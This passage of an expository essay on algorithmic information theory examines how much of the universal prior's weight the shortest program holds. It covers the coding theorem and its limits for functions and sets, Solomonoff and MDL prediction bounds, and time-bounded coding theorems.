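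Soares anticipated a similar objection about coordinates, that a program could avoid choosing a zero point by giving the particles' positions relative to one another. He replied that the program would still have to list the particles in some order. Ten identical particles can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, so picking one takes about 22 bits. But a program can save nearly all of these bits by numbering only the lists that run from left to right, though it then needs a fixed instruction for decoding the number.

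### Could physics show how large the share is?

Soares accepted the constant for finite strings but thought it was compatible with his argument. He assumed a constant of 10 bits, which he called very generous. The cluster of long programs can then outweigh the shortest program by at most a factor of 1,024. In some worlds the shortest program might supply 99% of the weight, and in others only about a thousandth. Soares thought our world was near the lower end, with the cluster outweighing the shortest program by a factor of perhaps 512.

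The shortest program and the others in its cluster all produce the same observations, so no experiment can distinguish between them or change their relative weights.

Physicists can count the equivalent formulations of a law, which gives a minimum for the combined weight. To find the shortest program's share of that weight, they would also need its length, and a known program gives only a maximum for that length. No general method can rule out a shorter program with the same output, and finding one nine bits shorter than the shortest known program would reduce the factor of 512 to 1.

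The shortest program's share of the weight also depends on the reference machine, and we can't determine by measurement which machine to use. For the same record of observations, the share is below a millionth on U_20, which ignores the first 20 bits of its input, and above 99.8% on W, which was built to have large shares.

A better version of Soares's argument compares two ways in which nature might have picked a world. Suppose that the probability of a record x was proportional either to m(x) or to 2^(-K(x)). After scaling each set of probabilities to add up to 1, we can divide the first probability of x by the second:

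evidence for m = average share / share of x

The average here is over all strings, weighted by m(x). If the average share is 1/2 and our world's share is 1/512, the observations favour m by a factor of 256. If the average is also 1/512, they favour neither. A small share is therefore evidence for alt-complexity only if it is below the average, and nobody knows how to calculate the share or the average for a realistic machine.

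### Why the proof breaks down for functions

The replies to Soares treated the universe as a finite string of observations, but his definition was about functions. Leon Lang argued in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025) that the coding theorem probably doesn't extend to functions.

In the proof for strings, a program's weight counts towards x as soon as the program halts with output x. For a function such as sorting, no finite number of correct outputs is enough to count a program's weight, because a program that sorts the first billion lists correctly may fail on the next. Lang cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program computes a given function.

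No algorithm decides which programs halt, but the codeword procedure still works because running a program that halts eventually confirms that it does. Undecidability alone therefore doesn't block the proof. For functions, however, no finite amount of running confirms that a program computes a given function. The more serious obstacle is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and produce rising estimates that converge to the combined weight of its function.

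To see why, suppose such an algorithm existed, and let s be the combined weight of the sorting function. For any program e, we can write a program S_e that responds to the nth list by running e for n steps. S_e then returns the sorted list, with an extra zero at the end if e has halted.

- If e never halts, S_e computes the sorting function, so the estimates for it eventually exceed s/2.
- If e halts at step t, S_e computes a faulty function, and different values of t give different functions. The weights of all functions add up to at most 1, so only finitely many of the faulty ones can weigh more than s/2. For all the others, the estimates never exceed s/2.

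An estimate above s/2 would therefore show that e never halts, once we had run e long enough to rule out the finitely many exceptional values of t. We could then decide for every program whether it halts, which is impossible.

The codeword procedure therefore lacks the rising estimates it needs. This doesn't prove that the shortest program's share can become arbitrarily small, and Lang allows that an entirely different proof might succeed. One of Lang's readers thought Gács's construction for growing sequences could be adapted to functions, but hadn't checked this carefully.

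Soares had noticed this difficulty in the 2022 discussion, where he wrote that grouping programs into clusters requires recognising which ones belong together. He was fairly sure that this was possible for gauges and knew that it was impossible in general. Two gauges are related by a known formula, so an algorithm can list the equivalent descriptions without deciding whether two arbitrary programs agree. Lang's objection therefore does not affect the reply about gauges, but it does apply to clusters of programs that compute the same function in unrelated ways.

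### Weights on hypotheses

Lang's essay is mainly about hypotheses that predict growing sequences. A hypothesis is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, such as "a fair coin" or "all zeros". Lang's universal monotone machine reads a self-delimiting description of a hypothesis from coin flips, then uses further flips to generate data from it. The weight of a hypothesis is the probability that the flips begin with one of its descriptions. If we multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gives to x and add the results, we get exactly M(x).

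These weights depend heavily on the machine. Lang's argument, which he credits to Cole Wyeth, uses a machine that accepts a description only if the input contains it twice. Every hypothesis still has a description, so the machine is still universal in Lang's sense. But a description of L bits now takes 2L bits, so its weight falls from 2^(-L) to 2^(-2L), and the combined weight of a hypothesis falls to its square or less. A weight of 2^(-20) shrinks by a factor of at least 2^20, and a weight of 2^(-1000) by at least 2^1000, so no constant factor bounds the drop for all hypotheses.

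M(x) still changes by at most a constant factor, because the input can begin with a doubled description of the original universal machine. Everything after that description counts as data, which needs no doubling. This includes the original description of "a fair coin", so its weight now belongs to the hypothesis M, a mixture of all the others, instead of to the hypothesis "a fair coin".

Wyeth's argument depends on a weak definition of universality, which requires only that every hypothesis have some description. We could also require that, for any other machine, there be a fixed compiler that makes that machine's descriptions work when placed in front of them. The doubling machine does not meet this requirement. Between any two machines that do, the weight of each hypothesis differs by at most a constant factor, for the same reason that m(x) does.

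Most authors avoid the problem by numbering the hypotheses with an algorithm and giving number i the weight 2^(-K(i)). A number is a finite string, so these weights, like m(x), are lower semicomputable and depend on the machine only up to a constant factor. But a list made from ordinary programs contains each hypothesis infinitely often, under different numbers. The coding theorem shows that each number's shortest program has a fixed share of that number's weight, but not that any one number has a fixed share of the hypothesis's weight.

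Let M' be the mixture that uses the standard weights. M and M' agree up to a constant factor, and Lang's proof is short:

1. M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it has some number j in the list. Its term in the sum gives M'(x) ≥ 2^(-K(j)) × M(x).
2. M' is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, after a small correction to its value for the empty string. It therefore has a description of some length L on the monotone machine, which gives M(x) ≥ 2^(-L) × M'(x).

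The proof uses only the fact that the standard weights are positive and lower semicomputable. Many other weights would work equally well, so Lang finds the choice of 2^(-K(i)) somewhat arbitrary.

Different weights can give identical predictions. Suppose there are three hypotheses: all zeros, all ones, and a single fair coin flip whose result repeats forever. Giving each a weight of 1/3 leads to the same predictions as giving the first two 1/2 each and the third nothing. One of Lang's readers asked why anyone should care about the weights, and Lang conceded that they make no practical difference to someone who uses only the predictions. According to another reply, some variants of AIXI use the weights directly, though this may be a defect of those variants.

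Wyeth also proposed a way to restore the coding theorem for hypotheses. In 1958 the logician Richard Friedberg constructed an algorithmic list that contains every computably enumerable set exactly once. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members. If a similar list exists for hypotheses, we could build a machine that runs a self-delimiting program to obtain a number i and then simulates the ith hypothesis in the list. Each hypothesis has only one number, so its combined weight is m(i). By the coding theorem, its shortest program supplies at least a fixed share of that weight.

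Nobody in the discussion could show that such a list exists. Wyeth called it an unverified guess that Hutter had once suggested, and thought Hutter probably didn't believe it. Mathematicians have found repetition-free lists for some families of computable objects and proved that other families have none.

Functions that may be undefined on some inputs can be listed without repetition, so the repair works for them without any guess. However, no algorithm can translate ordinary programs into their numbers on such a list. If one existed, we could compare those numbers to decide whether two programs compute the same function, which no algorithm can do. A machine built on the list therefore has no compiler for an ordinary programming language, and a function with a short Python program may need a far longer one on that machine.

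### How long can the shortest program be?

On machines with compilers, a function with a large combined weight must still have a fairly short program. For functions that answer every input, the branch-numbering argument for growing sequences gives a good bound. Let k be a whole number with w(f) > 2^(-k). The branches here are growing tables of answers, each produced by programs with a combined weight above 2^(-k). Tables that contradict each other come from different programs, so k-bit numbers are again enough to label the branches, and one of these numbers is eventually assigned to f's branch permanently.

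A program can therefore compute f from k and a k-bit number. If K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, this gives

K(f) ≤ A + 2 log2 A + constant

where A is the alt-complexity of f. For a function with a combined weight of 2^(-1000), the shortest program has at most about 1,020 bits plus the constant. Even if Lang is right that the two measures differ by more than a constant, for these functions the gap grows at most logarithmically.

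The argument requires the same programs to give the right answers to all inputs. *Descriptive Complexity of Computable Sequences Revisited* (Vereshchagin, 2019) describes computable sequences for which, for every n, some program of about m bits prints the first n digits when given n. Yet the shortest program for the whole sequence can be longer than 2^m bits, or than any other computable function of m chosen in advance. The short programs differ from one n to another, so they don't contribute to the weight of the whole sequence.

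Functions that are undefined on some inputs are harder. Such a function corresponds to the set of all its input–output pairs, and running a program for the function on every input in parallel lists this set. A hypothesis also corresponds to a set, which contains all true statements of the form "the probability of x is greater than q", where q is a fraction. In both cases, the question becomes how long the shortest program that lists a given set can be.

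A program that lists a set prints its members in any order and need not halt or announce that it has finished. Let m(A) be the probability that a machine fed with coin flips lists exactly the set A. In 1956 de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved that if this probability is positive, some program lists A. In 1977 Solovay limited the length of the shortest such program, I(A). Vereshchagin, in *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets* (2007), states the result as

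I(A) ≤ 3H(A) + 2 log2 H(A) + constant

where H(A) is -log2 m(A), rounded up.

The difficulty is that a set's weight can fall as well as rise. If a program has printed 3 and 5, its weight counts towards the set {3, 5}. If it then prints 8, its weight moves to {3, 5, 8}. An indexing program that has already printed 8 can't erase it, even if many other programs later end up printing only 3 and 5.

In Vereshchagin's version of Solovay's proof, the factor 3 has two sources. To find a set with a weight of more than 2^(-k), the proof builds about 2^(2k) candidate lists, so a candidate's number takes about 2k bits. The algorithm also needs about k bits of advice to determine when its estimates are reliable. For a finite set, the estimates eventually settle near the true weight, so the algorithm doesn't need the advice and the factor falls to 2.

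The number of candidates comes from a game invented by the logician Donald Martin. Fewer than 1,024 sets can have a weight of more than 2^(-10), but Martin's strategy uses 2,098,176 candidate lists to guarantee finding them all. Identifying a candidate by number therefore takes about 21 bits instead of 10. M. Ageev later proved that no strategy for the game can succeed with substantially fewer lists.

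In *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (2023), Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov reduced the factor from 3 to 2 for infinite sets as well. They proved that any such bound for finite sets carries over to infinite ones, apart from a logarithmic term. The table compares the known limits for an object with a combined weight of 2^(-1000), leaving out constants.

| Object | Maximum length of its shortest program |
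|---|---|
| Finite string | 1,000 bits |
| Function that answers every input | 1,020 bits |
| Finite set, 2007 bound | 2,020 bits |
| Any set, 1977 bound | 3,020 bits |
| Any set, current bound | 2,000 bits plus a logarithmic term |

In the last row, the shortest program's share could be as small as about 2^(-1000).

Shekhovtsov and colleagues carry the bound over by showing that every infinite set that is hard to list has a finite subset that is just as hard. They give every random input a slow copy, which lists only part of what the original has listed. When enough slow copies can stop at the same finite set, they stop there and move on only if one of the short programs being tested has listed exactly that set so far. Suppose the originals list an infinite set S. If a slow copy of one of them moves on infinitely often, some short program keeps matching it and lists exactly S. Otherwise,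 at least one group of slow copies stays forever at a finite part of S. No short program lists that finite part, although random inputs list it with nearly the same probability as S.

The best possible factor is still unknown. A version of the paper from November 2026 reduces the question to a game between cats and ants. The ants stand for random inputs and the cats for candidate lists. Each ant or cat sits at a finite set, and players can move it only to larger sets. Alice, who moves the cats, must keep one at every set that holds at least a fraction ε of the ants. If she moves a cat from {1} to {1, 2} to follow some ants, she can't move it back when other ants gather at {1}, so she has to send another.

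Alice needs more than 1/ε cats in general, since Bob, who moves the ants, can beat four cats when ε is 1/4. A number of cats proportional to 1/ε^2 is always enough, which gives the factor 2. If Alice had a computable winning strategy that used a number of cats proportional to 1/ε, the factor would fall to 1 and only a logarithmic gap would remain, as for functions defined on every input.

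## Can one predict from the shortest program alone?

To predict whether a 0 or a 1 will follow a sequence x, Solomonoff's method uses the ratio of two weights in the universal prior, M(x0) and M(x1). Even if the error in each weight is limited, the error in their ratio can be larger.

The calculation is easiest for finite strings, where the coding theorem applies. Suppose a finished record must be one of two strings, x or y. By the definition of the share,

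m(x) / m(y) = 2^(K(y) - K(x)) × (share for y) / (share for x)

For both x and y, the shortest program's share of the weight lies between 2^(-c) and 1. Replacing m by 2^(-K) can therefore change the odds by a factor of up to 2^c in either direction. If c is 10 and K(x) equals K(y), the odds based on the shortest programs are even, but the theorem allows true odds anywhere from 1:1,024 to 1,024:1, so the probability of x could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 99.9%. For growing sequences, the shares have no fixed minimum, so no constant limits the error.

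Small shares don't distort the odds between strings if every string has the same share. On U_20, which ignores its first 20 input bits, every shortest program is 20 bits longer than on U, so the odds are the same as on U, whether computed from the shortest programs alone or from the full prior. On W, where every share is above 99.8%, the two methods give odds within about 0.2% of each other.

In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Soares gives a small example where the shortest programs and the full sum favor different predictions. The data have ruled out every program except one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. The 4-bit program has a weight of 2/32 and the other three have a combined weight of 3/32, so the full sum gives 1 a probability of 60%. Comparing only the shortest program for each prediction, 2/32 against 1/32, gives 0 a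 probability of 67%.

### What the whole mixture guarantees

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that predictions from M have a finite expected total error if the data come from a computable probability measure μ. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the possible next symbols. As Hutter states the theorem, the expected total over all steps is at most K(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant.

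For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most about 693 plus the constant, whether the data contain a thousand symbols or a trillion. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) converts such totals into a number of bad predictions by dividing by the square of the largest acceptable error. Leaving out the constant, M's predictions here should miss the true probability by more than 0.1 at most about 69,300 times.

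The proof uses only one property of M, called dominance. M is a weighted sum of hypotheses that includes μ with some weight w, so M(x) is at least w × μ(x) for every x. Therefore μ never gives the data more than 1/w times the probability that M does.

This factor is a product with one term for each symbol, so its logarithm is a sum of the terms' logarithms. The expected value of each logarithm is the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities, a measure of how far apart they are. This is at least as large as the squared error at that step, so the expected squared errors add up to at most ln(1/w), which is K(μ) × ln 2 if w is 2^(-K(μ)).

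*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the same proof with w as the combined weight of all descriptions of μ. If μ has 1,024 equally short descriptions, the bound is ln 1,024, or about 6.9, lower than if only one of them counted.

### Following the shortest program

Hutter studied prediction with 2^(-Km(x)), the weight of the shortest program whose output begins with x, in place of M(x). The predicted value for a next symbol b is 2^(-Km(xb)) divided by 2^(-Km(x)). By arithmetic coding, 2^(-Km(x)) also dominates every computable measure. But the proof above fails here, because the predicted values for 0 and 1 can add up to more than 1.

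Suppose first that the data are deterministic, such as the binary digits of π, and that the shortest program for the whole sequence has s bits. Then the true next symbol gets a value of exactly 1 except at s steps or fewer, because each lower value means Km has grown by at least one bit, and Km never exceeds s.

The wrong symbol can get a value of 1 as well, however. Hutter builds a universal machine on which this happens for an absurdly long time. With s = 64, the machine works as follows:

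- The input of 64 zeros prints zeros forever.
- Every other 64-bit input, except 64 ones, prints its own particular number of zeros and then switches to ones.
- After 64 ones, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input.

If the data are all zeros, then at each of the first 2^64 - 2 steps some 64-bit program predicts that a 1 comes next. The shortest program for another 0 also has 64 bits, so the two symbols tie about 1.8 × 10^19 times. Scaling the values to add up to 1 turns each tie into a prediction of 50% for each symbol. Scaling doesn't restore the proof, because each tie halves the scaled weight of the true sequence, so the scaled weights lose dominance.

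M avoids this problem on this machine. At step t, about 2^64 - t programs of 64 bits are still consistent with the data, and only one of them predicts a 1. If we leave out the ordinary universal machine's contribution, the probabilities that M assigns to a 1 sum to only about 44 over all these steps.

Hutter's example is nearly the worst possible. Among strings that match the true sequence except in their last symbol, none is the beginning of another, so the weights of their shortest programs add up to at most 1. If the true sequence's shortest program has s bits, each tie uses 2^(-s) of this total, so there can be at most 2^s ties. Predictions from the shortest program therefore eventually become correct, but for s = 500 this bound allows ties at each of the first 2^500 steps.

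Hutter also proved a bound proportional to the cube of Km. The factor of proportionality depends on the machine and can be exponentially large, as the example shows. Hutter left open whether any universal machine has a factor of reasonable size.

### Noisy data

With random data, predictions from the shortest program may never become correct. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the predicted values can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If a biased coin gives a 1 with probability 3/8, every prediction is wrong by at least 1/8, however long the data. Scaling the values for 0 and 1 to add up to 1 allows other predictions, such as 1/3, 2/3 and 4/5. But if the coin's probability is 5/12, which is midway between 1/3 and 1/2, the scaled predictions are always wrong by at least 1/12.

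Vitányi and Li argued in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2000) that in the overwhelming majority of cases the shortest program dominates enough to be used for prediction. They proved that, along a random sequence, predictions from the shortest program agree with the true probabilities up to a constant factor. Hutter accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion, because a constant factor can reverse a preference between two symbols.

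For example, a machine might copy its input after a leading 1 but hold back the output until the next 0 appears. A program that prints a string ending in 1 must then contain an extra 0. So the shortest program for x1 is one bit longer than the one for x0, and the scaled prediction for 0 is 2/3 even if the data are fair coin flips.

Suppose that guessing 0 when a 1 comes costs one dollar, and guessing 1 when a 0 comes costs 67 cents. For a fair coin, it is best to guess 1 every time, which costs 33 cents per guess on average. Someone who trusts the predicted probability of 2/3 for a 0 guesses 0 every time and pays 50 cents on average. The machine becomes universal if it simulates an ordinary universal machine whenever its input begins with a long block of zeros, and with high probability the bad predictions remain.

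These machines are contrived, and Hutter does not suggest that predictions from Km fail on sequences that occur in practice. But the examples show that no guarantee like the one Solomonoff proved for M can hold for Km on every universal machine.

Predictions from K(x), the length of the shortest halting program for x, can fail even on very simple data. Hutter describes a machine on which the programs for x1 are another machine's programs for x plus one bit, and the programs for x0 are those same programs plus two bits. K(x0) is then always one bit more than K(x1), so the prediction is a 1 even after a million zeros. The problem is again the requirement that programs halt. Summing the weights of all halting programs would not help, because m(x0) is always exactly half of m(x1) on this machine.

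### Choosing one hypothesis

Statisticians avoid the restriction to powers of two by choosing among hypotheses that state probabilities. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, selects the hypothesis Q with the smallest value of

K(Q) - log2 Q(x)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to encode the data given the hypothesis. A 30-bit hypothesis that gives the data probability 2^(-100) totals 130 bits, so it beats a 10-bit hypothesis that gives the data probability 2^(-130), which totals 140 bits. Poland and Hutter point out that many common machine learning methods approximate MDL, for example by fitting a neural network with a complexity penalty and predicting with that network alone.

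Poland and Hutter proved that MDL's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the true source is among the hypotheses. When the true hypothesis has weight w, the mixture's expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w). For a version of MDL that finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol and scales the results, their bound is 1/w + ln(1/w). For the more usual version, which selects one hypothesis from the data so far and uses its prediction, the bound is 21/w.

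| Description of the true hypothesis | Bound for the mixture | Bound for MDL (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 1,031 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 | 1.05 million |
| 100 bits | 69 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

A simple example shows that the larger bound is not an artefact of the proof. Take 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight. The true one predicts ones forever. The others predict ones until they switch permanently to zeros, the first at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on up to step 1,023.

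At each of these steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0. It has the same weight as the true one, so the first version of MDL gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. The squared error is 1/2 at each step, or 511.5 in total.

The mixture also gives weight to the hypotheses whose switch is still to come. At the first step, 1,023 hypotheses predict a 1 and one predicts a 0, so the mixture gives the 0 a probability of 1/1,024. This probability rises as the data rule out hypotheses, reaching 1/2 at step 1,023. The mixture's total squared error is about 1.3.

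### Being wrong many times in turn

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, explains the difference with a list of deterministic hypotheses, ordered from simplest to most complex. MDL predicts with the first hypothesis on the list that fits the data so far. When a prediction fails, MDL discards that hypothesis and moves to the next one that fits. If the true hypothesis is number n on the list, MDL can make up to n - 1 mistakes, one for each simpler hypothesis. There can be almost 2^K hypotheses simpler than one with a K-bit description, hence the exponential bound.

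Now suppose that each prediction is the weighted majority vote of all surviving hypotheses. When a prediction is wrong, the hypotheses that made it hold at least half of the surviving weight, and they all drop out. After e mistakes, at most 2^(-e) of the weight remains. The true hypothesis never drops out, so its weight w is at most 2^(-e), and the number of mistakes is at most log2(1/w).

If number i on the list has a weight proportional to 1/i^2 and the truth is number one million, MDL may make 999,999 mistakes, while the majority makes at most about 40. Forecasting several steps ahead multiplies both limits by the number of steps, because it may take that many steps to detect a mistake.

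Some forecasts concern the whole future, such as whether every further raven will be black. For these, neither method has a bound that depends only on the complexity of the truth. If one hypothesis predicts ones forever and another predicts n ones followed by zeros, telling them apart takes n steps, however large n is. Hutter proved that MDL's probabilities for all such events still converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For mixtures, this follows from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

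### When a large total does little harm

The exponential bound can also hold for ordinary coins. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the hypotheses are a fair coin and N biased ones, which give heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. All the hypotheses have equal weight, and the true coin is fair. MDL's total squared error is at least (N - 4)/84, which grows in proportion to N, while the mixture's bound grows only with the logarithm of N.

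But with the coins, the squared error after n flips shrinks roughly as 1/n, whereas in the example with the switches MDL gave the wrong symbol a probability of 1/2 at every step. The total error for the coins becomes large only because this 1/n decline continues for a number of flips exponential in N. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice and suggest that total error may be the wrong measure of how fast a method learns.

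Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, found that, for certain important sets of coins, MDL has error bounds comparable to the mixture's. If the hypotheses have continuous parameters, neither method's total error is finite. According to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the total then grows only with the logarithm of time, and under additional assumptions, such as independent data, MDL does about as well as the mixture.

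A single hypothesis can even have an advantage over a mixture. Solomonoff's theorem gives convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal mixture that fails to converge on a particular sequence, even though that sequence is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin.

Milovanov (2020) outlines the construction in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*. Let α be a random number between 0 and 1 that an algorithm can approximate from below. The mixture gives nearly all its weight to the hypothesis that the data are the binary digits of a number below α. Suppose the data match α so far and α's next digit is 0. A 1 would make the number larger than α, so this hypothesis predicts a 0 with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. If the data are the digits of α itself, this happens at every 0.

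Milovanov avoids the problem by predicting from the computable measure Q with the smallest value of 3K(Q) - log2 Q(x). Requiring Q to be computable excludes measures like the one based on α. Because K(Q) is multiplied by 3, only finitely many measures can be chosen along any random sequence, and those for which the sequence isn't random eventually stop being chosen. The predictions therefore converge on every random sequence.

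The proved bound on the expected total error is still exponential in K(μ), proportional to K(μ) × 2^(1.5 K(μ)). It allows exponentially many hypotheses to take turns as the best one. Milovanov knows of no sequence on which this happens, so a much smaller bound may be possible.

### When one program is enough

For long data from a deterministic source, the shortest program is enough for prediction. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives a short proof that a mixture's predictions converge in this case. As the observed sequence grows, its weight cannot rise, and it never falls below the weight of the true hypothesis. The weight therefore approaches a positive limit, so the ratio of each weight to the previous one approaches 1.

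For M(x), this limit is the combined weight of all programs that print the whole infinite sequence. Other programs eventually contribute almost nothing. The programs that remain all print the same future symbols, so one can predict with any of them, however small the shortest one's share is.

No general method can determine when the data are long enough. The number of symbols a short program prints before it first differs from the true one can grow faster than any computable function of the short program's length. The theorems limit the number of mistakes but not when the last one occurs.

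One hypothesis is also enough if it holds almost all the weight. After data x, the current weight of each hypothesis Q is its original weight multiplied by Q(x). If one hypothesis holds 99% of the total, the mixture's probability for the next symbol differs from that hypothesis's own by at most one percentage point.

The leading hypothesis need not be the true one. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the data are all zeros, and the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/8. A rival with a weight of 7/8 assigns probability 2^(-t) to a 1 at step t. It assigns a probability of about 29% to an endless run of zeros, which is enough to keep it ahead of the true hypothesis forever. Predicting with it does little harm, because by step 20 it assigns a 1 a probability of less than one in a million.

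A finite string with a shorter program than another is guaranteed to have more weight only if the difference in length exceeds c, which may be hundreds of bits. Data can give one hypothesis a lead this large over another. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the true hypothesis gains an average of about 0.53 bits per flip over the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so about 400 flips are usually enough to overcome a 200-bit disadvantage in initial weight.

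## What changes if running time counts?

The universal prior weights programs by length alone, so two programs of equal length have equal weight even if one halts after a second and the other after 10^100 years. The coding theorem relies on this, because the indexing program may run for longer than any computable function of its length.

We can make time count either by excluding programs that exceed a time limit or by reducing the weight of slow ones. A string might then have many long, fast programs with a large combined weight, but no short, fast one. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) lists the existence of such strings as an open question, and it is still open for ordinary deterministic programs.

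### Trying every setting

Suppose a program consists of 1,000 bits of instructions and a 100-bit setting, and runs for t steps. A tenth of the 2^100 settings produce x, and the rest produce various other outputs. The cluster for x then has about 2^97 programs of 1,100 bits each.

As with gauges, one shorter program can run every setting and use an index to pick out x. The online essay *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* describes a version that sorts the outputs by the number of settings that produce them, and calls the method "computationally absurd". At most ten outputs can each come from at least a tenth of the settings, so the index needs four bits. If the index and the code for looping and sorting take 50 bits, this tally program is 1,050 bits long. But it needs at least 2^100 × t steps. If t is a billion, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 trillion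 years.

The table compares weights with and without a penalty for time, taking one program in the cluster as the unit.

| | Length in bits | Steps | Weight 2^(-length) | Weight 2^(-length)/time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program in the cluster | 1,100 | t | 1 | 1 |
| Whole cluster | 1,100 each | t each | 2^97 | 2^97 |
| Tally program | 1,050 | 2^100 × t | 2^50 | 2^(-50) |

Without the penalty, the tally program weighs about 2^(-47) times as much as the cluster, and this ratio hardly changes as the setting gets longer. With the penalty, the ratio is 2^(-147), and each additional bit in the setting halves it. Trying all settings of k bits saves about k bits of length, which multiplies the weight by 2^k, but takes 2^k times as long, which divides the weight by 2^k. So the tally program weighs no more than a single program in the cluster, and the cluster outweighs it by a factor of about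 2^k or more.

However, a cleverer program might be both short and fast. For gauges, a rule such as "set the first dial to zero" gives such a program. Without a rule like this, we could try settings that are easy to describe, such as all zeros, all ones or the first 100 binary digits of π. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that 100 such settings would all fail is about 1 in 38,000. Specifying one that works would take only a few bits.

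The cluster might still avoid every simple setting, but then the program would in effect check within t steps whether its setting is simple, and produce x only if it isn't. Whether fast programs can detect every kind of simplicity is a question for complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

### A list that hits every cluster

The programs in a cluster don't have to share any instructions. Solomonoff's string from the porch story has 2^50 programs of 110 bits. Suppose they all finish within t steps. A random 110-bit string is one of them with probability 2^(-60), so a list of 2^66 such random strings should contain about 64 of these programs. At most 2^60 outputs can have clusters this large, and the chance that any of those clusters has no program on the list is less than one in a billion.

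A 66-bit number is therefore enough to pick out a program for x from the list. Unlike the tally program, a program that used this number would run only one entry. But it would have to contain the list, which is far too long.

Antunes and Fortnow replaced the random list with the output of a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator turns a short seed into a longer string that tests of limited power can't distinguish from a random one. Suitable generators exist if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, even when the circuits contain gates that solve certain very hard problems in one step. This assumption is plausible but unproved.

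Under this assumption, Antunes and Fortnow proved a coding theorem for programs that finish within a time limit polynomial in the length of x. The shortest program for x has at least 1/p of the combined weight, where p is some polynomial in the length of x, but it may need a larger polynomial time limit than the others. This minimum share shrinks as strings get longer, whereas the original theorem's minimum is the same for all strings. If p were the square of the length, for example, the minimum share for a million-bit string would be 10^(-12).

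### Supplying the random bits separately

We can avoid the unproved assumption by giving the program random bits that don't count towards its length. The program can work from 67 random strings of 110 bits each instead of the whole random list. To generate entry number i, it adds the strings that correspond to the 1s among i's 66 binary digits, then adds the 67th string. The addition is digit by digit, without carrying.

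Any two entries of the new list are independent, which is enough for the list to contain a program for x with probability at least 63/64. Someone who has the 7,370 random bits can then recover x from a 66-bit number, in little more time than a program in the cluster takes.

*Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu, Oliveira and Zimand, 2022) proves a general theorem of this kind without any assumption. If a randomised algorithm outputs x with probability δ, then for at least two thirds of the possible random strings, some fast program outputs x when given that random string. The program's length is log2(1/δ), plus a term proportional to the logarithm of the algorithm's running time. Flipping coins to choose a program and running it for t steps is a randomised algorithm, so δ can be the combined weight of all programs that output x within t steps.

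This doesn't give any single program a large share of the weight, because different random strings may need different programs. In *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024) note that program length defined this way is essentially -log2 of the time-limited combined weight. They find this length technically useful but somewhat artificial as a measure of compression, since the sender and receiver would have to share the random bits.

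### Programs that flip their own coins

Time limits cause no difficulty if a fast algorithm can compute the total probability of all strings up to any given string. Fortnow (2026) gives a short proof in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* As in arithmetic coding, each string x gets a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability μ(x), and about log2(1/μ(x)) bits are enough to specify a point in that stretch. A program can then find x by binary search, comparing the point at each step with the total probability up to a middle string. For 1,000-bit strings, this takes about 1,000 comparisons.

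The combined weight of fast programs is a sum over exponentially many programs, and we know of no fast way to compute it. Producing random samples can be much easier than computing probabilities. Fortnow's example uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. We can quickly choose a random r and output the pair (f(r), r). If we could also quickly compute the total probability of all pairs up to a given point, we could recover r from f(r) by binary search.

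For distributions that are only easy to sample, the proved results use Levin's measure of cost, Kt(x), which is the smallest value of

length + log2(running time)

over all programs for x. A 100-bit program that takes 2^30 steps has a cost of 130. In the randomised version, rKt(x), the program can flip coins, and it must output x with a probability of at least 2/3.

Letting programs flip coins can greatly lower a string's complexity, measured as program length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022), the fastest known deterministic method for constructing an n-bit prime takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so it guarantees only that some 1,000-bit prime has a complexity of about 500 plus a small term. With randomised programs, infinitely many primes have complexities that grow more slowly than any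 power of n.

In *An Efficient Coding Theorem*, Lu and Oliveira (2021) proved the first unconditional coding theorem for randomised programs. If a fast algorithm outputs an n-bit string x with probability δ, then rKt(x) is at most a constant times log2(1/δ), plus a term proportional to log n. Lu and colleagues reduced the constant to 2, apart from smaller terms.

In the proof, the decoder runs the sampling algorithm about 1/δ times to get a list of candidates that probably includes x. A codeword of about log2(1/δ) bits then distinguishes x from the other candidates. If δ is 2^(-30), the decoder runs the algorithm about a billion times, which adds 30 to the complexity bound, and the codeword adds another 30. The total of 60 corresponds to a weight of 2^(-60), or δ². The theorem therefore guarantees only about a fraction δ of the original weight δ, and that fraction shrinks as strings become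 less probable.

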